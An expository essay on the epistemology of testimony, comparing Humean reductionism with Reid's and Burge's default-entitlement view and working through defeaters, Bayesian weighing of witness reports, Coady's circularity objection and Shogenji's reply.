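# Reductionism and anti-reductionism about testimony: when is it justified to believe what one is told?

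## What it takes to be justified in believing what one is told

The epistemology of testimony is the branch of the theory of knowledge that studies beliefs people form on the word of others. Most of what anyone believes comes from others in this way, including history, geography, nearly all of science, the day's news and the date of one's own birth. Axel Gelfert points out in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Testimony* (2018) that most philosophers agree people can learn from one another like this. Philosophers disagree about how and when it happens. Reductionists, whose view goes back to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs independent grounds for trusting a speaker. Anti-reductionists (also called non-reductionists) follow Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid and hold that a hearer may believe a speaker by default, unless there is reason to doubt.

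In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Nick Leonard compares two cases. In the first, a friend tells a fan that his favourite team won last night. The fan knows that she is a highly reliable sports reporter and has no reason to doubt her on this occasion, so he believes her. His belief is clearly justified. In the second, he hears the same news from a stranger. He has no idea whether the stranger usually speaks the truth, but he has no good reason to doubt the news, and he believes it. Leonard says it is "a lot less clear" whether this belief is justified.

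Suppose the team did win, so that the fan ends up with the same true belief in both cases. He has no reason for doubt in either, so the cases differ only in his reasons for trust, and the dispute is about whether a hearer needs such reasons. But the fan may have a reason to trust even the stranger, since he knows enough about people and football to think that few would bother to lie about a score. A reductionist can accept that reason, so the stranger case is a test only if the fan lacks reasons of that sort too.

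### Testimony, justification and defeaters

"Testimony" here means any assertion, spoken or written, that someone offers as true. Philosophers use the word for a doctor's diagnosis, a newspaper report or directions from a passer-by, as well as for what a witness says in court. "Speaker" and "hearer" therefore include writers and readers.

Some philosophers have wanted a narrower definition. C. A. J. Coady, whose 1992 book *Testimony* did much to revive the subject, proposed that a statement counts as testimony only if it is evidence for what it states, comes from someone with the relevant competence or credentials, and bears on an unresolved question for people who need evidence about it. Leonard gives a counterexample to the first condition. Someone whom the hearer knows to be wildly unreliable on the subject announces that humans spontaneously combust all the time. That person has surely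 testified, though the testimony is worthless as evidence. The broad definition also suits the present dispute better, because if only competent people could testify, a hearer might have no way of telling whether a statement was testimony.

Believing on testimony means believing what a speaker asserted because the speaker asserted it. Concluding from a hoarse voice that the speaker has a cold does not count, because it is an inference from a symptom. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, also excludes a listener who notes which noises go with which states of the world but does not take the noises as speech.

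A justified belief is one held on a good enough basis, and it need not be true. If the reliable reporter misread the score, the fan's belief is false, but he has done nothing wrong in holding it. A belief can also be true without being justified, as when a gambler is right about a result that he believes because of a dream.

Knowledge requires truth as well as justification, and since a 1963 paper by Edmund Gettier most epistemologists have accepted that even a justified true belief may not be knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* illustrates this with a well-known case from Alvin Goldman. Henry drives through a town full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look real from the road. By luck he glances at one of the few real barns and thinks "there's a barn". His belief is true and he had every reason to hold it, yet it seems wrong to say that he knows,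 because he would have been fooled if he had looked a moment earlier. Reductionists and anti-reductionists disagree chiefly about justification, that is, about whether a hearer has a good enough basis for a belief, regardless of whether the belief turns out to be knowledge.

Leonard uses "justified", "warranted" and "entitled" interchangeably. Tyler Burge, a leading anti-reductionist, distinguishes entitlement from justification and reserves "justification" for cases where the believer is aware of what supports the belief. The basic dispute does not depend on this distinction, so "justified" will cover both here.

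Justification can also be lost, and whatever cancels it is called a defeater. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of each main kind. Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field and believes that there is a sheep there. Then the owner tells her that there are no sheep in the field. This is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think her belief false. In the other example, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red on an assembly line, and the superintendent explains that red lamps are shining on them to show up hairline cracks. This is an undercutting defeater. It gives the visitor no reason to think that the widgets are some other colour, but it removes the reason for thinking that they are red, since they would look red under those lamps in any case.

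A league table showing a defeat would rebut what the friend told the fan. If he learned that she had slept through the match and was guessing, that would undercut her testimony, and he would again have no idea who won.

A defeater can itself be defeated. If Mary discovers that the "owner" was a passing prankster, she may justifiably go back to believing in the sheep. A hearer can also have a defeater without noticing it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Leonard distinguishes psychological defeaters, which are doubts or beliefs the hearer has, from normative ones, which the hearer ought to have given the evidence. If someone has plenty of evidence that a friend is unreliable, never letting himself draw that conclusion does not make him justified in believing the friend.

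### The two principles

With those terms in hand the rival views can be put exactly, following Leonard's formulations.

Reductionists accept the positive-reasons requirement, under which a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if and only if the hearer has (a) positive reasons, not ultimately resting on testimony, for thinking the speaker's testimony reliable, and (b) no undefeated defeater indicating that the testimony is false or unlikely to be true.

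Anti-reductionists accept a default entitlement to believe testimony, which means that a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if the hearer has no undefeated defeater indicating that the testimony is false or unlikely to be true.

Reductionists hold that a hearer is justified in believing what she is told if and only if she has positive reasons and no undefeated defeater. Anti-reductionists hold that having no undefeated defeater is enough, but they agree that a hearer who has one is not justified. Both sides also agree that a hearer with positive reasons and no undefeated defeater is justified. They disagree only about a hearer who has neither, and so has no evidence either way about whether to trust the speaker. Anti-reductionists therefore do not let anyone believe anything, and reductionists need not be suspicious of everyone, since they can trust friends, doctors and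 newspapers when they have suitable reasons.

Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, gives an example of a disputed case. A stranger mentions that she grew up in Spokane, a city her hearer has never heard of. The hearer has no particular evidence that she is trustworthy or untrustworthy. Anti-reductionists say the hearer may take her word for it, by a rule that Burge calls the Acceptance Principle, under which a person may accept what someone intelligibly presents as true unless there are stronger reasons not to. Graham calls the opposite attitude "Buyer beware!"

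The size of the disputed area depends on how much it takes to defeat a "default entitlement", so the term can mean quite different things. Fricker, who opposes such an entitlement, distinguishes strong evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy from anything that merely raises a question about the speaker's trustworthiness. Suppose the stranger who reports the score is wearing the rival team's scarf and smirking. This raises the question but hardly proves that he is lying. If the smirk is enough to cancel the right to believe him, the default entitles hearers to believe much less than it seems to, because conditions like this are common. If only strong evidence is enough, the default covers a great many doubtful speakers, and the charge that it licenses gullibility looks more serious.

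The same goes for positive reasons. A strict reductionist might require a record of the speaker's past reports, which most strangers can't supply. A lenient one might accept the hearer's general knowledge that people seldom get their own home town wrong. The woman from Spokane then passes easily, and reductionists and anti-reductionists agree about her. Much of the apparent disagreement about examples comes from people making different assumptions about what the hearer already knows.

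Reductionists and anti-reductionists each appeal to cases that the other side has trouble explaining. Reductionists describe a reader who comes across an anonymous blog by chance. If the absence of doubt were sufficient for justification, the reader could believe whatever the blogger wrote, which seems irresponsible. Anti-reductionists describe a traveller who arrives in an unfamiliar country, asks someone in the street for directions to the hotel, and believes the answer. The traveller seems justified, despite knowing almost nothing about the person or how honest people there tend to be. Both reactions are natural, and neither side's principle, in its simplest form, easily accounts for both.

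### What is reduced to what

Coady introduced the terms "reductionism" and "anti-reductionism" in 1973. Reductionists hold that when testimony justifies a belief, the justification comes from more basic sources, namely perception, memory and inference. They can still think that testimony is important and that no one could manage without it.

Leonard's illustration is a friend who says that he has got a puppy. The hearer's reasoning, laid out in full, runs like this:

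1. My friend said that he got a puppy.
2. Relying on what people say is generally a reliable way to form true beliefs.
3. So my friend got a puppy.

The first line comes from perception, since the hearer heard the words. Memory supports the second, since he recalls that what people told him in the past mostly turned out right. He reaches the third by ordinary inductive inference. None of these sources is peculiar to testimony, and the hearer could reason in the same way from a thermometer that has been accurate so far. Reductionists differ over the second line. Some want a premise about testimony in general, as here, while others want one about this friend and this kind of subject, but the reasoning has the same form.

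Fricker describes the problem as a gap between "S asserted that P" and "P", where S is the speaker and P is the claim. Because people assert false things, a hearer needs justification for moving from the first to the second. In her view, the hearer can either infer P, using only familiar deductive and inductive principles and premises that experience supports, or rely on a special right to trust speakers that needs no supporting evidence. Reductionists think such an inference is possible and sufficient, while anti-reductionists think hearers may rely on a further rule specific to testimony.

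Reductionists and anti-reductionists disagree about what a hearer must be able to say when someone challenges a belief based on testimony. If hearers have a special right to trust what they are told, "someone told me so" is a complete answer until a defeater turns up. Reductionists think the hearer must also give some reason why the speaker was worth believing.

For a hearer's reasoning to count as learning from testimony, the linking premise must concern the speaker, and the hearer must be able to have evidence for it without already having checked the claim. Fricker takes some care to avoid a linking premise such as "if the stranger says that the team won, then the team won". A fan who was at the match knows that this conditional is true, whatever he thinks of the stranger, because he already knows that the team won. He has learned nothing from the stranger's word.

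How demanding this is for hearers depends on whether they must actually go through the reasoning. Graham (2018), in *Formulating reductionism about testimonial warrant and the challenge from childhood testimony*, takes reductionism to require reasons of the right kind, justified in the right way, and "actively deployed" by the hearer. Robert Audi's view is milder. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, he holds that people form beliefs from testimony directly, without inference, but that other beliefs they could cite in support justify them. On this view, the hearer has the three-line argument about the puppy available but need never go through it.

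### How people believe, whether speakers are truthful, and what hearers need

The dispute is about when people are justified in believing what they are told, and it is easy to confuse with two questions of fact. The first is how people actually come to believe what they hear. Psychologists can study whether hearers accept statements automatically or weigh them up, and they might find that people mostly accept them automatically. That would not show that people are justified in doing so, because a common way of forming beliefs can still be unjustified.

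Smith (2023), in *Doxastic Justification and Testimonial Beliefs*, argues that people cannot help drawing on their accumulated memories and beliefs whenever they accept someone's word, and he takes this as a strong reason to modify or reject anti-reductionism. If he is right about the psychology, hearers with nothing else to go on are rare or non-existent, and the pure stranger case is something of a philosopher's construction. That may make the dispute matter less, but it less obviously shows that the default principle is false. An anti-reductionist can grant that hearers always bring something extra and still maintain that they would have been justified without it.

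The other factual question is whether speakers mostly tell the truth. Fricker warns against confusing this with the question of whether hearers have a right to trust them. Suppose nine out of ten strangers in some town report football scores correctly. If the fan knows this and relies on it, he is reasoning inductively from a fact about the local people, as a reductionist recommends. If he doesn't know it, he can't offer it as a reason for his belief. An anti-reductionist may want to appeal to general truthfulness to explain why hearers have a right to trust, but ordinary hearers don't have to know this explanation.

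The two questions cannot always be separated, however. Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs, so a reliabilist has to look at how accurate speakers and hearers are before deciding whether a default right exists. Burge also ties entitlement to reliability, but only in normal conditions. Graham explains that, for Burge, a hearer who has unknowingly ended up among habitual liars may still be entitled to believe them. Fricker instead starts from the idea that a believer must be able to defend the belief, so for her the hearer's own grasp of the situation matters from the start. Some of the disagreement about testimony is therefore a disagreement about justification in general.

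The two principles disagree about what a hearer needs in order to be justified. This matters most in practice when nobody can check a claim alone, as with warnings that AI may cause a catastrophe. If the default entitlement holds, someone with no evidence for or against the people giving the warning may believe them. Under the positive-reasons requirement, that person first needs grounds for trusting them, such as their track record.

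## Hume's view: trust in testimony rests on experience

The classic form of reductionism comes from Hume's *Of Miracles*, section 10 of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Hume wanted to show that no human report of a miracle could support a religion, so he first had to explain why anyone should believe reports of any kind. His explanation takes up only a few paragraphs, and a reader can accept it without sharing his opinion of religion.

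Hume holds that, on questions of fact, a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence", and that this evidence always comes from experience. When one kind of event has always followed another, a person may expect it again with full confidence, and Hume calls this a proof. When the record is mixed, the wise man counts the cases on each side and subtracts the smaller number from the larger. His expectation is doubtful if a hundred cases favour an outcome and fifty oppose it, but fairly strong if only one opposes it. Hume calls these weaker conclusions probabilities.

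He then applies the rule to testimony. Put in steps, the argument runs:

1. One fact is evidence of another only if experience has shown that facts of those two kinds go together.
2. That someone has reported an event is one fact, and that the event happened is another. No necessary link joins them.
3. So a report is evidence of the event only as far as experience has found that reports match the facts.

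Hume thought that we can learn how things in nature are connected only from experience. Nobody could know before experience, for example, that fire consumes wood. He saw no reason to make an exception for human testimony. Someone can say that a bridge is down whether or not it is, so a hearer with no experience of people could not work out from the words alone that the road ahead is blocked.

Experience also teaches hearers some of the reasons reports usually turn out true. People have fairly good memories, some inclination to tell the truth, and a sense of shame when caught lying. Hume says that we would place no confidence in what people say if we had not discovered these qualities in human nature. Someone who is delirious or notorious for lying therefore has no authority. Hume adds that hearers should be less confident when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character,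 stand to gain from being believed, hesitate, or insist too strongly.

Hume knew that people often believe more than they should. He says they listen eagerly to travellers' tales of sea monsters because wonder is a pleasant feeling. In country towns, he says, the whole neighbourhood reports that two young people of equal rank will marry as soon as they have met twice. Sensible people ignore such rumours until they have better evidence, because they know from experience how much everyone enjoys spreading them.

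### Weighing a report against the unlikelihood of what it reports

A hearer mainly has to judge the witness when the reported event is ordinary. If the event is unusual, experience also counts against the report, and Hume says the hearer must weigh that experience against the experience that supports trusting the witness. He cites a Roman saying, "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato", which allowed that a story could be too incredible to believe even from someone as trusted as Cato.

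Hume's best-known example is an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts he heard of frost. Although the prince was mistaken, Hume says that he "reasoned justly". Water had always been liquid in his experience, so he was right to want very strong testimony before believing that it could turn solid. In a note Hume adds that the prince had no experience of water in cold climates, so frost was merely extraordinary to him and fairly strong testimony could have established it.

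Hume defines a miracle as a violation of a law of nature, so uniform experience counts against it. He concludes that testimony can establish a miracle only if the falsehood of the testimony would be even more miraculous. If someone tells him that a dead man has come back to life, he weighs the probability that the speaker is lying or mistaken against the probability that the event happened.

Testimony can still justify believing very strange things. Hume imagines that authors in every language agree that the whole earth was dark for eight days from 1 January 1600, and that travellers from all countries bring back the same tradition. He thinks philosophers should then accept the darkness as certain and look for its causes. He also imagines that all historians of England agree that Queen Elizabeth died on that same day, that her physicians and the whole court saw her both before and after her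 death, and that a month after her burial she returned and ruled for three more years. He would believe that she had faked her death. Many analogies suggest that nature can decay and break down, so very extensive testimony could establish a worldwide darkness. But nothing in experience resembles a resurrection, and trickery and folly are common.

Hume's way of combining the two sides, by subtraction, does not work well. A record of 1,050 cases against 1,000 leaves the same remainder as a record of 100 against 50, although it is far more evenly balanced. Probability theory has a better rule, Bayes's theorem, which is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a claim with a probability of 1% has odds of 1 to 99. The rule is:

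posterior odds = prior odds × P(report if true) / P(report if false)

The prior odds are the odds before the hearer receives the report, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. P(report if true) is the probability that the witness would make this report if the claim were true, and P(report if false) is the probability that the witness would make it if the claim were false. The higher the first probability is relative to the second, the more the report should raise the hearer's odds.

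Suppose a rare heron visits a lake on one day in a hundred. A birdwatcher reports it on 90% of the days when it is there. On 5% of the days when it is absent, she mistakes another bird for it and reports seeing it. Today she reports seeing it. Her report is 18 times as likely if the heron is there as if it is absent (90% divided by 5%), so the odds that it is there rise from 1:99 to 18:99, a probability of about 15%.

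Counting days gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 days, the heron is there on 100, and the birdwatcher reports it on 90 of them. It is absent on 9,900, and she wrongly reports it on 495 of those. So 90 of her 585 reports are true. Her eyesight is as good as it seemed, but the heron is there so rarely that her false reports outnumber her true ones. If it were there on half of all days, her report would make its presence about 95% probable.

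Hume's maxim about miracles follows from the same calculation. A hearer should think a reported event probably happened only if it is more probable that the event happened and the witness reported it than that it did not happen and the witness reported it anyway. In the lake example, the second possibility is more than five times as probable as the first.

A second birdwatcher, just as good as the first, also reports the heron. If his report is independent of hers, it multiplies the odds by 18 again, to 324 to 99, and the probability rises to about 77%. The reports are independent if, whether or not the heron is there, the first makes the second neither more nor less likely. A man who simply repeats what the first birdwatcher told him would say the same thing whether or not the heron was there, so the two probabilities in the fraction are equal, the fraction is 1, and the hearer's probability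 stays at 15%.

Witnesses can also be partly independent. Suppose that the second man copies her on half the days and looks for himself on the other half. Given that she has reported the heron, he will report it 95% of the time if it is there and 52.5% of the time if it is not. The fraction is then only about 1.8, and the probability rises from 15% to about 25%. Two birdwatchers who have never spoken may also fail to be independent, if the same odd-looking common heron fooled them both. Independence also explains why the testimony in Hume's example of eight days of darkness is convincing. If every author had taken the story from a single chronicle, their agreement would be little better evidence than the chronicle alone.

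Hume's warning signs mostly affect the bottom of the fraction, which is the probability of hearing the report if it is false. An eager gossip may report an engagement in 90% of the cases where there is one and in 45% of the cases where there is none. The fraction is then 2, so the gossip's news raises a probability of 1% only to about 2%.

But an unlikely event is not always hard to establish. Richard Price, a contemporary of Hume, used lotteries to argue against him on this point. When a newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery with a million tickets, readers rightly believe it, even though that number had only a one-in-a-million chance of winning. The formula explains why. If another number had won, a misprint could have produced any of 999,999 wrong numbers, so it was also very unlikely to produce this one. If the newspaper gets the number right 99% of the time and its errors fall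 evenly on all the other numbers, the reader should be 99% confident. Hume's argument about miracles survives this objection where false reports are not spread evenly, and people who invent marvels or get carried away by them tend to tell the same few kinds of story.

### Whether Hume was a global reductionist

Global reductionism is the view that a hearer needs reasons to think testimony in general is reliable. Philosophers commonly attribute it to Hume, but his text does not settle whether he held it. O'Brien (2020), in *Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony*, describes the usual reading of Hume as a reductionist and illustrates it with a hearer who believes Martha because he has regularly seen her tell the truth, which is a reason to trust only Martha. Hume writes of "the veracity of human testimony", which sounds global, but also of particular kinds of report and the character of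 particular witnesses.

Scholars also disagree about whose experience Hume had in mind. Coady took him to mean that each person must use their own perception to confirm other people's reports. *Against Coady on Hume on Testimony* rejects this individualist reading as inadequate. Hume's text gives the rejection some support, because he says that nobody has ever observed a dead man come to life "in any age or country", which no one could know from personal experience. Either he did not mean to limit hearers to what they have seen for themselves, or he overlooked how much of "our" experience comes from other people.

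Faulkner (1998), in *David Hume's Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony*, agrees that Hume was a reductionist but thinks most readers have misunderstood the reduction. On his interpretation, observing that reports match the facts gives people knowledge of human nature, and that knowledge is what justifies them in believing testimony. This fits the passage about memory, truthfulness and shame. It also makes Hume's position harder to attack, because someone who understands why people tell the truth can judge kinds of reports they have never checked.

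### Objections to global reductionism

Whoever first held it, global reductionism has an obvious attraction. The traveller who asks a stranger the way to the hotel has no evidence about that stranger. But as Shogenji (2006), in *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*, points out, she has plenty of experience of other people, and it tells her that what they say is usually true. She can draw on it without knowing anything about the man in front of her. For this to work in general, three things have to hold:

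- It makes sense to ask how reliable testimony in general is, and the answer bears on the report in hand.
- The hearer's reasons for thinking testimony reliable do not themselves rest on testimony.
- The hearer has enough such reasons, mainly from having found that what people said matched the facts.

Coady argued, in his 1973 paper *Testimony and Observation* and again in his 1992 book, that no one can satisfy the last two conditions together. Hume says that trust in testimony comes from "our observation" that reports match facts, and Coady asked whose observation this is. If it is what people in general have observed, each hearer knows most of it only from others, so the argument relies on what it was supposed to support. If it is only what the hearer has personally observed, there seems to be far too little of it. Shogenji calls this the "circular-or-scarce" objection.

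The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how the circle arises. A hearer asks Bill whether something Alice said is true, then asks Carly whether Bill is trustworthy. To find out whether Carly is trustworthy, he must either go back to Alice or Bill or ask a fourth person, and so on without end. He can stop only by seeing for himself.

Coady called it absurd to suppose that each of us has done "anything like the amount of field-work" needed to base our trust in testimony on our own experience. Many people have never seen a baby born. Few have examined the circulation of the blood, the geography of the world or a fair sample of their own country's laws, or made the observations that show that the lights in the night sky are immensely distant bodies.

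People check a great many reports without noticing. Someone who confirms ten a day (the milk is in the fridge, the shop is shut, the bus leaves at nine) will have confirmed 73,000 in twenty years. But nearly all of these reports concern nearby, everyday matters on which people have little reason to lie and little chance of being wrong, so they are a poor basis for trusting historians and astronomers. Coady's examples are therefore better read as an objection about which reports people can check than about how many.

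The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Fricker, rather than Coady, with a separate objection to the condition that testimony in general should have some reliability worth knowing. People give testimony about quantum mechanics, politics and their own taste in music. They are nearly always right about their taste in music and much less often right about politics. A single figure for the reliability of testimony would average over subjects with little in common, and a hearer who relied on it would trust people's political claims too much and claims about their musical taste too little.

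A global reductionist can reply that averages are useful to people who know nothing more specific. An insurer that knows only a driver's age uses the average for that age until it has more specific information. But a hearer nearly always knows something more specific, such as whether the speaker is talking about music or politics, so the overall average is hardly ever the right figure to use. If she instead uses the average for a kind of testimony, she has to decide which kind a report belongs to. A nurse's remark that the local hospital is about to close might count as medical testimony, local news, office gossip or politics, and each of these has a different record of accuracy. Fricker concluded that hearers should look for reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion, a view known as local reductionism.

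### Coady's community of false reporters

Coady's other argument concerns an assumption behind Hume's whole approach. If people learned from experience that reports match facts, experience could in principle have taught them the opposite. Coady asks whether that is possible. He imagines a community of Martians whose language human visitors seem to have translated. The Martians have words for naming and describing the things around them. But when one Martian tells another about something out of sight, the visitors, who can look for themselves, always find that the report is false.

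Coady argues that the description is incoherent. The visitors would have no reason to think that these utterances were reports. The Martians could not be using them to inform one another, since anyone who relied on them would be misled every time. It is also hard to see how young Martians could learn what the words mean, or why the visitors should go on trusting their own translation. If a word they have translated as "tree" is regularly used where there are no trees, the obvious conclusion is that it doesn't mean "tree".

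Coady meant the case to show that nobody can first collect reports and then discover whether they tend to be true, because there can be no reports unless what people say agrees to some extent with how things are. If he is right, Hume's second step, that no necessary link joins reports to facts, is false of testimony as a whole, though still true of any single report. The Metanexus essay *The Epistemology of Testimony* describes this as a transcendental argument, which starts from something plainly real, here a public language, and works out what must be true for it to exist. Coady drew on Donald Davidson, who held that nobody can interpret a stranger's speech without assuming that much of it is true. Coady used his conclusion to support a default right to trust testimony.

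Shogenji quotes an illustration of the point from Leslie Stevenson. Someone learning a foreign language without help wonders whether a certain word means "bitter". He finds out by noticing that people say it when they taste things he also finds bitter. In doing so, he already seems to assume that they are reporting the taste truthfully.

The argument probably rules out a community where every report is false, but it allows a good deal of falsehood. Parents could speak truthfully to their child about cups, cats and the weather, and lie about everything she cannot see, such as foreign countries, the past and the family's money. She would still learn the language, and she would understand the lies. So a shared language requires truth about the kinds of thing that people learn words from, which is the same narrow range in which hearers can check reports for themselves. It gives no assurance about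 distant or difficult subjects, where Coady most wanted to show that trust is legitimate.

### Shogenji's and Lyons's replies

Shogenji accepts that an interpreter has to assume that testimony is credible, but he thinks "assume" is ambiguous. It can mean taking something as true until contrary evidence appears, which a reductionist cannot do here. It can also mean adopting something as a hypothesis to test whether its consequences turn out as expected, as scientists regularly do without believing the hypothesis in advance.

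His example is the French word "amer". The interpreter does not first presume that the speakers are truthful and then work out the meaning. He tests two claims together, that "amer" means bitter and that testimony is generally credible. If both are true, he should expect to hear the word when a speaker tastes something that he himself finds bitter. Shogenji writes this in the notation of probability. Let I be the interpretation, C the credibility of testimony, O the observation, and B* the interpreter's background beliefs with C taken out. Then:

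P(I and C | O and B*) > P(I and C | B*), because P(O | I and C and B*) > P(O | B*)

The upright bar means "given". The observation makes the joint hypothesis more probable because the observation is more probable if that hypothesis is true. The reasoning is not circular, because no term on the right-hand side depends on assuming credibility.

This could work quickly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the interpreter initially gives the joint hypothesis a 10% chance. Speakers who taste something bitter say "amer" 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Each time a speaker tastes something bitter and says "amer", the odds rise by a factor of 4.5, so three such cases raise the probability from 10% to about 91%.

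On this account, the Martians are not a problem for a reductionist. If testimony were not generally credible, the interpreter's hypothesis would keep failing and he would never translate anything. By the time he understands people, he already has evidence that they are mostly truthful, because the observations that supported his translation also supported that conclusion. Shogenji says that this holds for a young child too, since her parents make a point of saying words while she can see what they refer to.

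He answers the objection that the evidence for testimony is either circular or scarce along the same lines. Hearers seldom see what someone has reported, but they often see its consequences. His example is a report that it is snowing in Maine. A hearer further south can look at the roof of a train that has come from Maine, and if there is snow on it, the report gains support, and so does testimony in general.

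But she probably knows where the train came from only because someone told her. Shogenji therefore counts as evidence only the fact that people have said these things, not the truth of what they said. She has heard that it is snowing in Maine and that southbound trains usually come from there. If testimony is generally credible, she should expect snow on the roof; otherwise she has no particular reason to expect any. Seeing the snow makes it more probable that testimony is credible, and she has not presupposed that it is.

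People get this kind of confirmation whenever the world turns out as they expected from what others have told them, which happens constantly. A single instance may count for very little, but if each one multiplies the odds by just 1.05, and they are independent, a hundred multiply the odds by about 130. Including these confirmations also makes Coady's sample much less skewed. Few patients can check pharmacology, but many notice whether the tablets work, and a passenger who has never surveyed the Atlantic can see whether the plane lands in New York.

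This seems to answer the charge of circularity. Hearers can use testimony to test testimony if they treat its credibility as an open question and are ready to lower their confidence when expectations fail. Shogenji explicitly assumes that perception and memory are credible, and he sets out to show only that a hearer's trust *could* be justified from her own evidence by standard rules of inference, even if she cannot carry out the inference herself. Someone who thinks hearers must actually go through the reasoning will say that he has shown too little.

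A more serious limit is that the observations don't favour "testimony is generally credible" over "testimony is credible about things in plain view". Both hypotheses predict equally strongly that people will say "amer" when they taste something bitter, and by the odds formula, an observation that two hypotheses make equally likely cannot favour either. A child whose parents lie about everything out of sight would collect the same evidence from learning to talk as a child with honest parents. Shogenji's train example extends the support to reports about distant places, but only where those reports have consequences that a hearer can notice. Much of history has few such consequences, and so do many claims about other people's motives or the far future.

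Lyons made a different argument in *Testimony, Induction and Folk Psychology* (1997). He objected that Coady had pictured the reductionist as a behaviourist who records the sounds people make and the facts, then counts how often the two agree. People also have an everyday understanding of beliefs, wishes and motives, which philosophers call folk psychology, and Lyons argued that much of it does not rest on testimony. Even if a hearer has never checked a report about a parcel, she can use this understanding to reason that the neighbour was at home when the parcel came, would have noticed it, and has no motive to lie about it.

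Hume, as Faulkner reads him, would have welcomed this argument, since it justifies trust through knowledge of human nature. Shogenji doubts that such appeals escape the dilemma. He says that people's knowledge of human nature comes partly from testimony, and that what they have learned at first hand might again be too little. His doubt seems stronger against some parts of folk psychology than others. People observe daily that others dislike looking foolish, and that someone in the room has seen the dog come in, and these observations support a good deal of trust in ordinary eyewitnesses. Folk psychology gives less support for trust on specialist subjects. It may suggest that an astronomer is sincere, but a hearer cannot learn from it whether astronomers can measure the distance of a star. Shogenji notes that experts face high penalties for false statements, which is a good reason to trust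 them, but most people know about those penalties only through testimony.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is an open question whether the reductionists' answers to their critics succeed, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers now accept Hume's position in full or nearly so. Many still think that a hearer needs positive reasons, but almost none of them require enough confirmed cases to support every belief taken from others. Shogenji and Lyons together make it plausible that most adults have some reason to think that people usually tell the truth, and that this reason does not presuppose the credibility of testimony. The objection that testimony is too mixed a class remains, because a hearer who knows that people are usually right can infer very little from this about whether a particular stranger is right about a subject on which people are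 often wrong.

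## The default entitlement view, from Reid to Burge

Global reductionists had to find enough evidence, none of it taken from testimony, that people usually speak the truth. Anti-reductionists think hearers do not need this evidence. They have defended this view in several quite different ways, and most later arguments develop something Thomas Reid said against Hume.

### Reid's two principles

The classic statement of the default entitlement view is in *The Philosophy of Reid*, a later edition of Reid's *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764). Reid compares believing testimony with perceiving things. In both cases, he thinks, a person passes from a sign to a belief about what it signifies. A sensation of touch is a sign that a body is hard, and a word is a sign of what the speaker thinks. People can read some signs, such as an angry face, without learning how, but they have to learn words, and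 Reid thinks this raises a difficulty.

A child can learn from experience only how the people around her have used the word "milk" in the past, and they are free to use it differently tomorrow. They have not promised to go on as before, and a promise would not help, because she would have to trust its words. As Reid remarks, nobody with common sense takes "a man's own word for his honesty". He concludes that people expect others to use words honestly, and that this expectation doesn't come from experience, reasoning or agreement.

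Reid explains our trust in testimony by two instincts, which he believes God designed to fit together. The principle of veracity is a tendency to speak the truth and to use words to convey one's real thoughts. The principle of credulity is a tendency to believe what other people say. Reid uses the word "credulity" for want of a better name and doesn't mean it as an insult.

According to Reid, even the greatest liars speak the truth a hundred times for every lie. He compares telling the truth to eating, which people do from appetite, and lying to taking medicine, which nobody does without some further purpose. He attributes truthfulness to instinct rather than to moral or prudential reasons, because children tell the truth before they can understand such reasons, and because he finds no such motive in himself when he makes an ordinary remark.

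To show that credulity is an instinct too, Reid imagines people who have no inclination either to believe or to disbelieve what they are told. They would accept nobody's word without positive evidence that the speaker was truthful, and most of them could not find reasons to believe a thousandth part of what they heard. If trust came from experience, it would grow with experience. The experienced and the shrewd would trust the most, because they would be best at finding reasons, while children would believe nothing and so could not be taught. In fact, he says, children trust without limit until they meet with deceit, and experience then makes them more careful.

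This is a good argument against the view that experience makes people believe testimony, but a weaker one against Hume's claim that experience justifies them in believing it. Hume never supposed that people wait for evidence before they believe, and he complained about how eagerly they accept travellers' tales. He could say that children believe first and become justified later. But that would make most of what a five-year-old has learned unjustified, and she will build on it for the rest of her life.

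Reid also needs to show that people have a right to rely on their instinct to believe what they are told. He argues that all reasoning starts from principles that reasoning cannot support, and that these principles have the same authority as reason because nature gave people both. His best example is what he calls the inductive principle, the instinctive belief that nature will go on as it has in the past. He and Hume agree that everyone relies on this belief, although no one can show from experience that it is true without already assuming it. Hume's account of testimony depends on it, because a hearer needs it to infer from the truth of past reports that the next one will be true. A reductionist therefore already trusts one instinct without evidence, and needs to explain why hearers may not trust another.

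One explanation is that nobody can reason about matters of fact without induction, whereas a person can suspend judgement about a particular stranger's story and get along well. The two instincts also go wrong in different ways, as Reid points out. A child who runs away from the surgeon after a painful inoculation has misread nature, but people can mislead a hearer who has understood them perfectly.

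Reid's default trust in testimony is also weaker than it first sounds. He says that adults learn to suspect some testimony and find good reasons to rely completely on other testimony. When witnesses are numerous, honest and disinterested, and could not have colluded, their testimony gains so much strength that, by comparison, "its native and intrinsic authority is very inconsiderable". So a stranger's bare word counts for something, but in serious matters most of the support comes from the kinds of reason Hume listed.

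### How far the parallel with perception goes

In a 1785 qualification quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reid wrote that we rely on a person's authority when we believe testimony, but not when we believe our senses. Philosophers who think hearers need reasons to believe testimony have emphasized this difference. Paul Faulkner and Jennifer Lackey both argue that speakers can lie, while the objects we see cannot. A sharper version of the argument is that free choices don't follow laws as physical events do, so testimony can't have the regularity that makes it safe to trust the senses.

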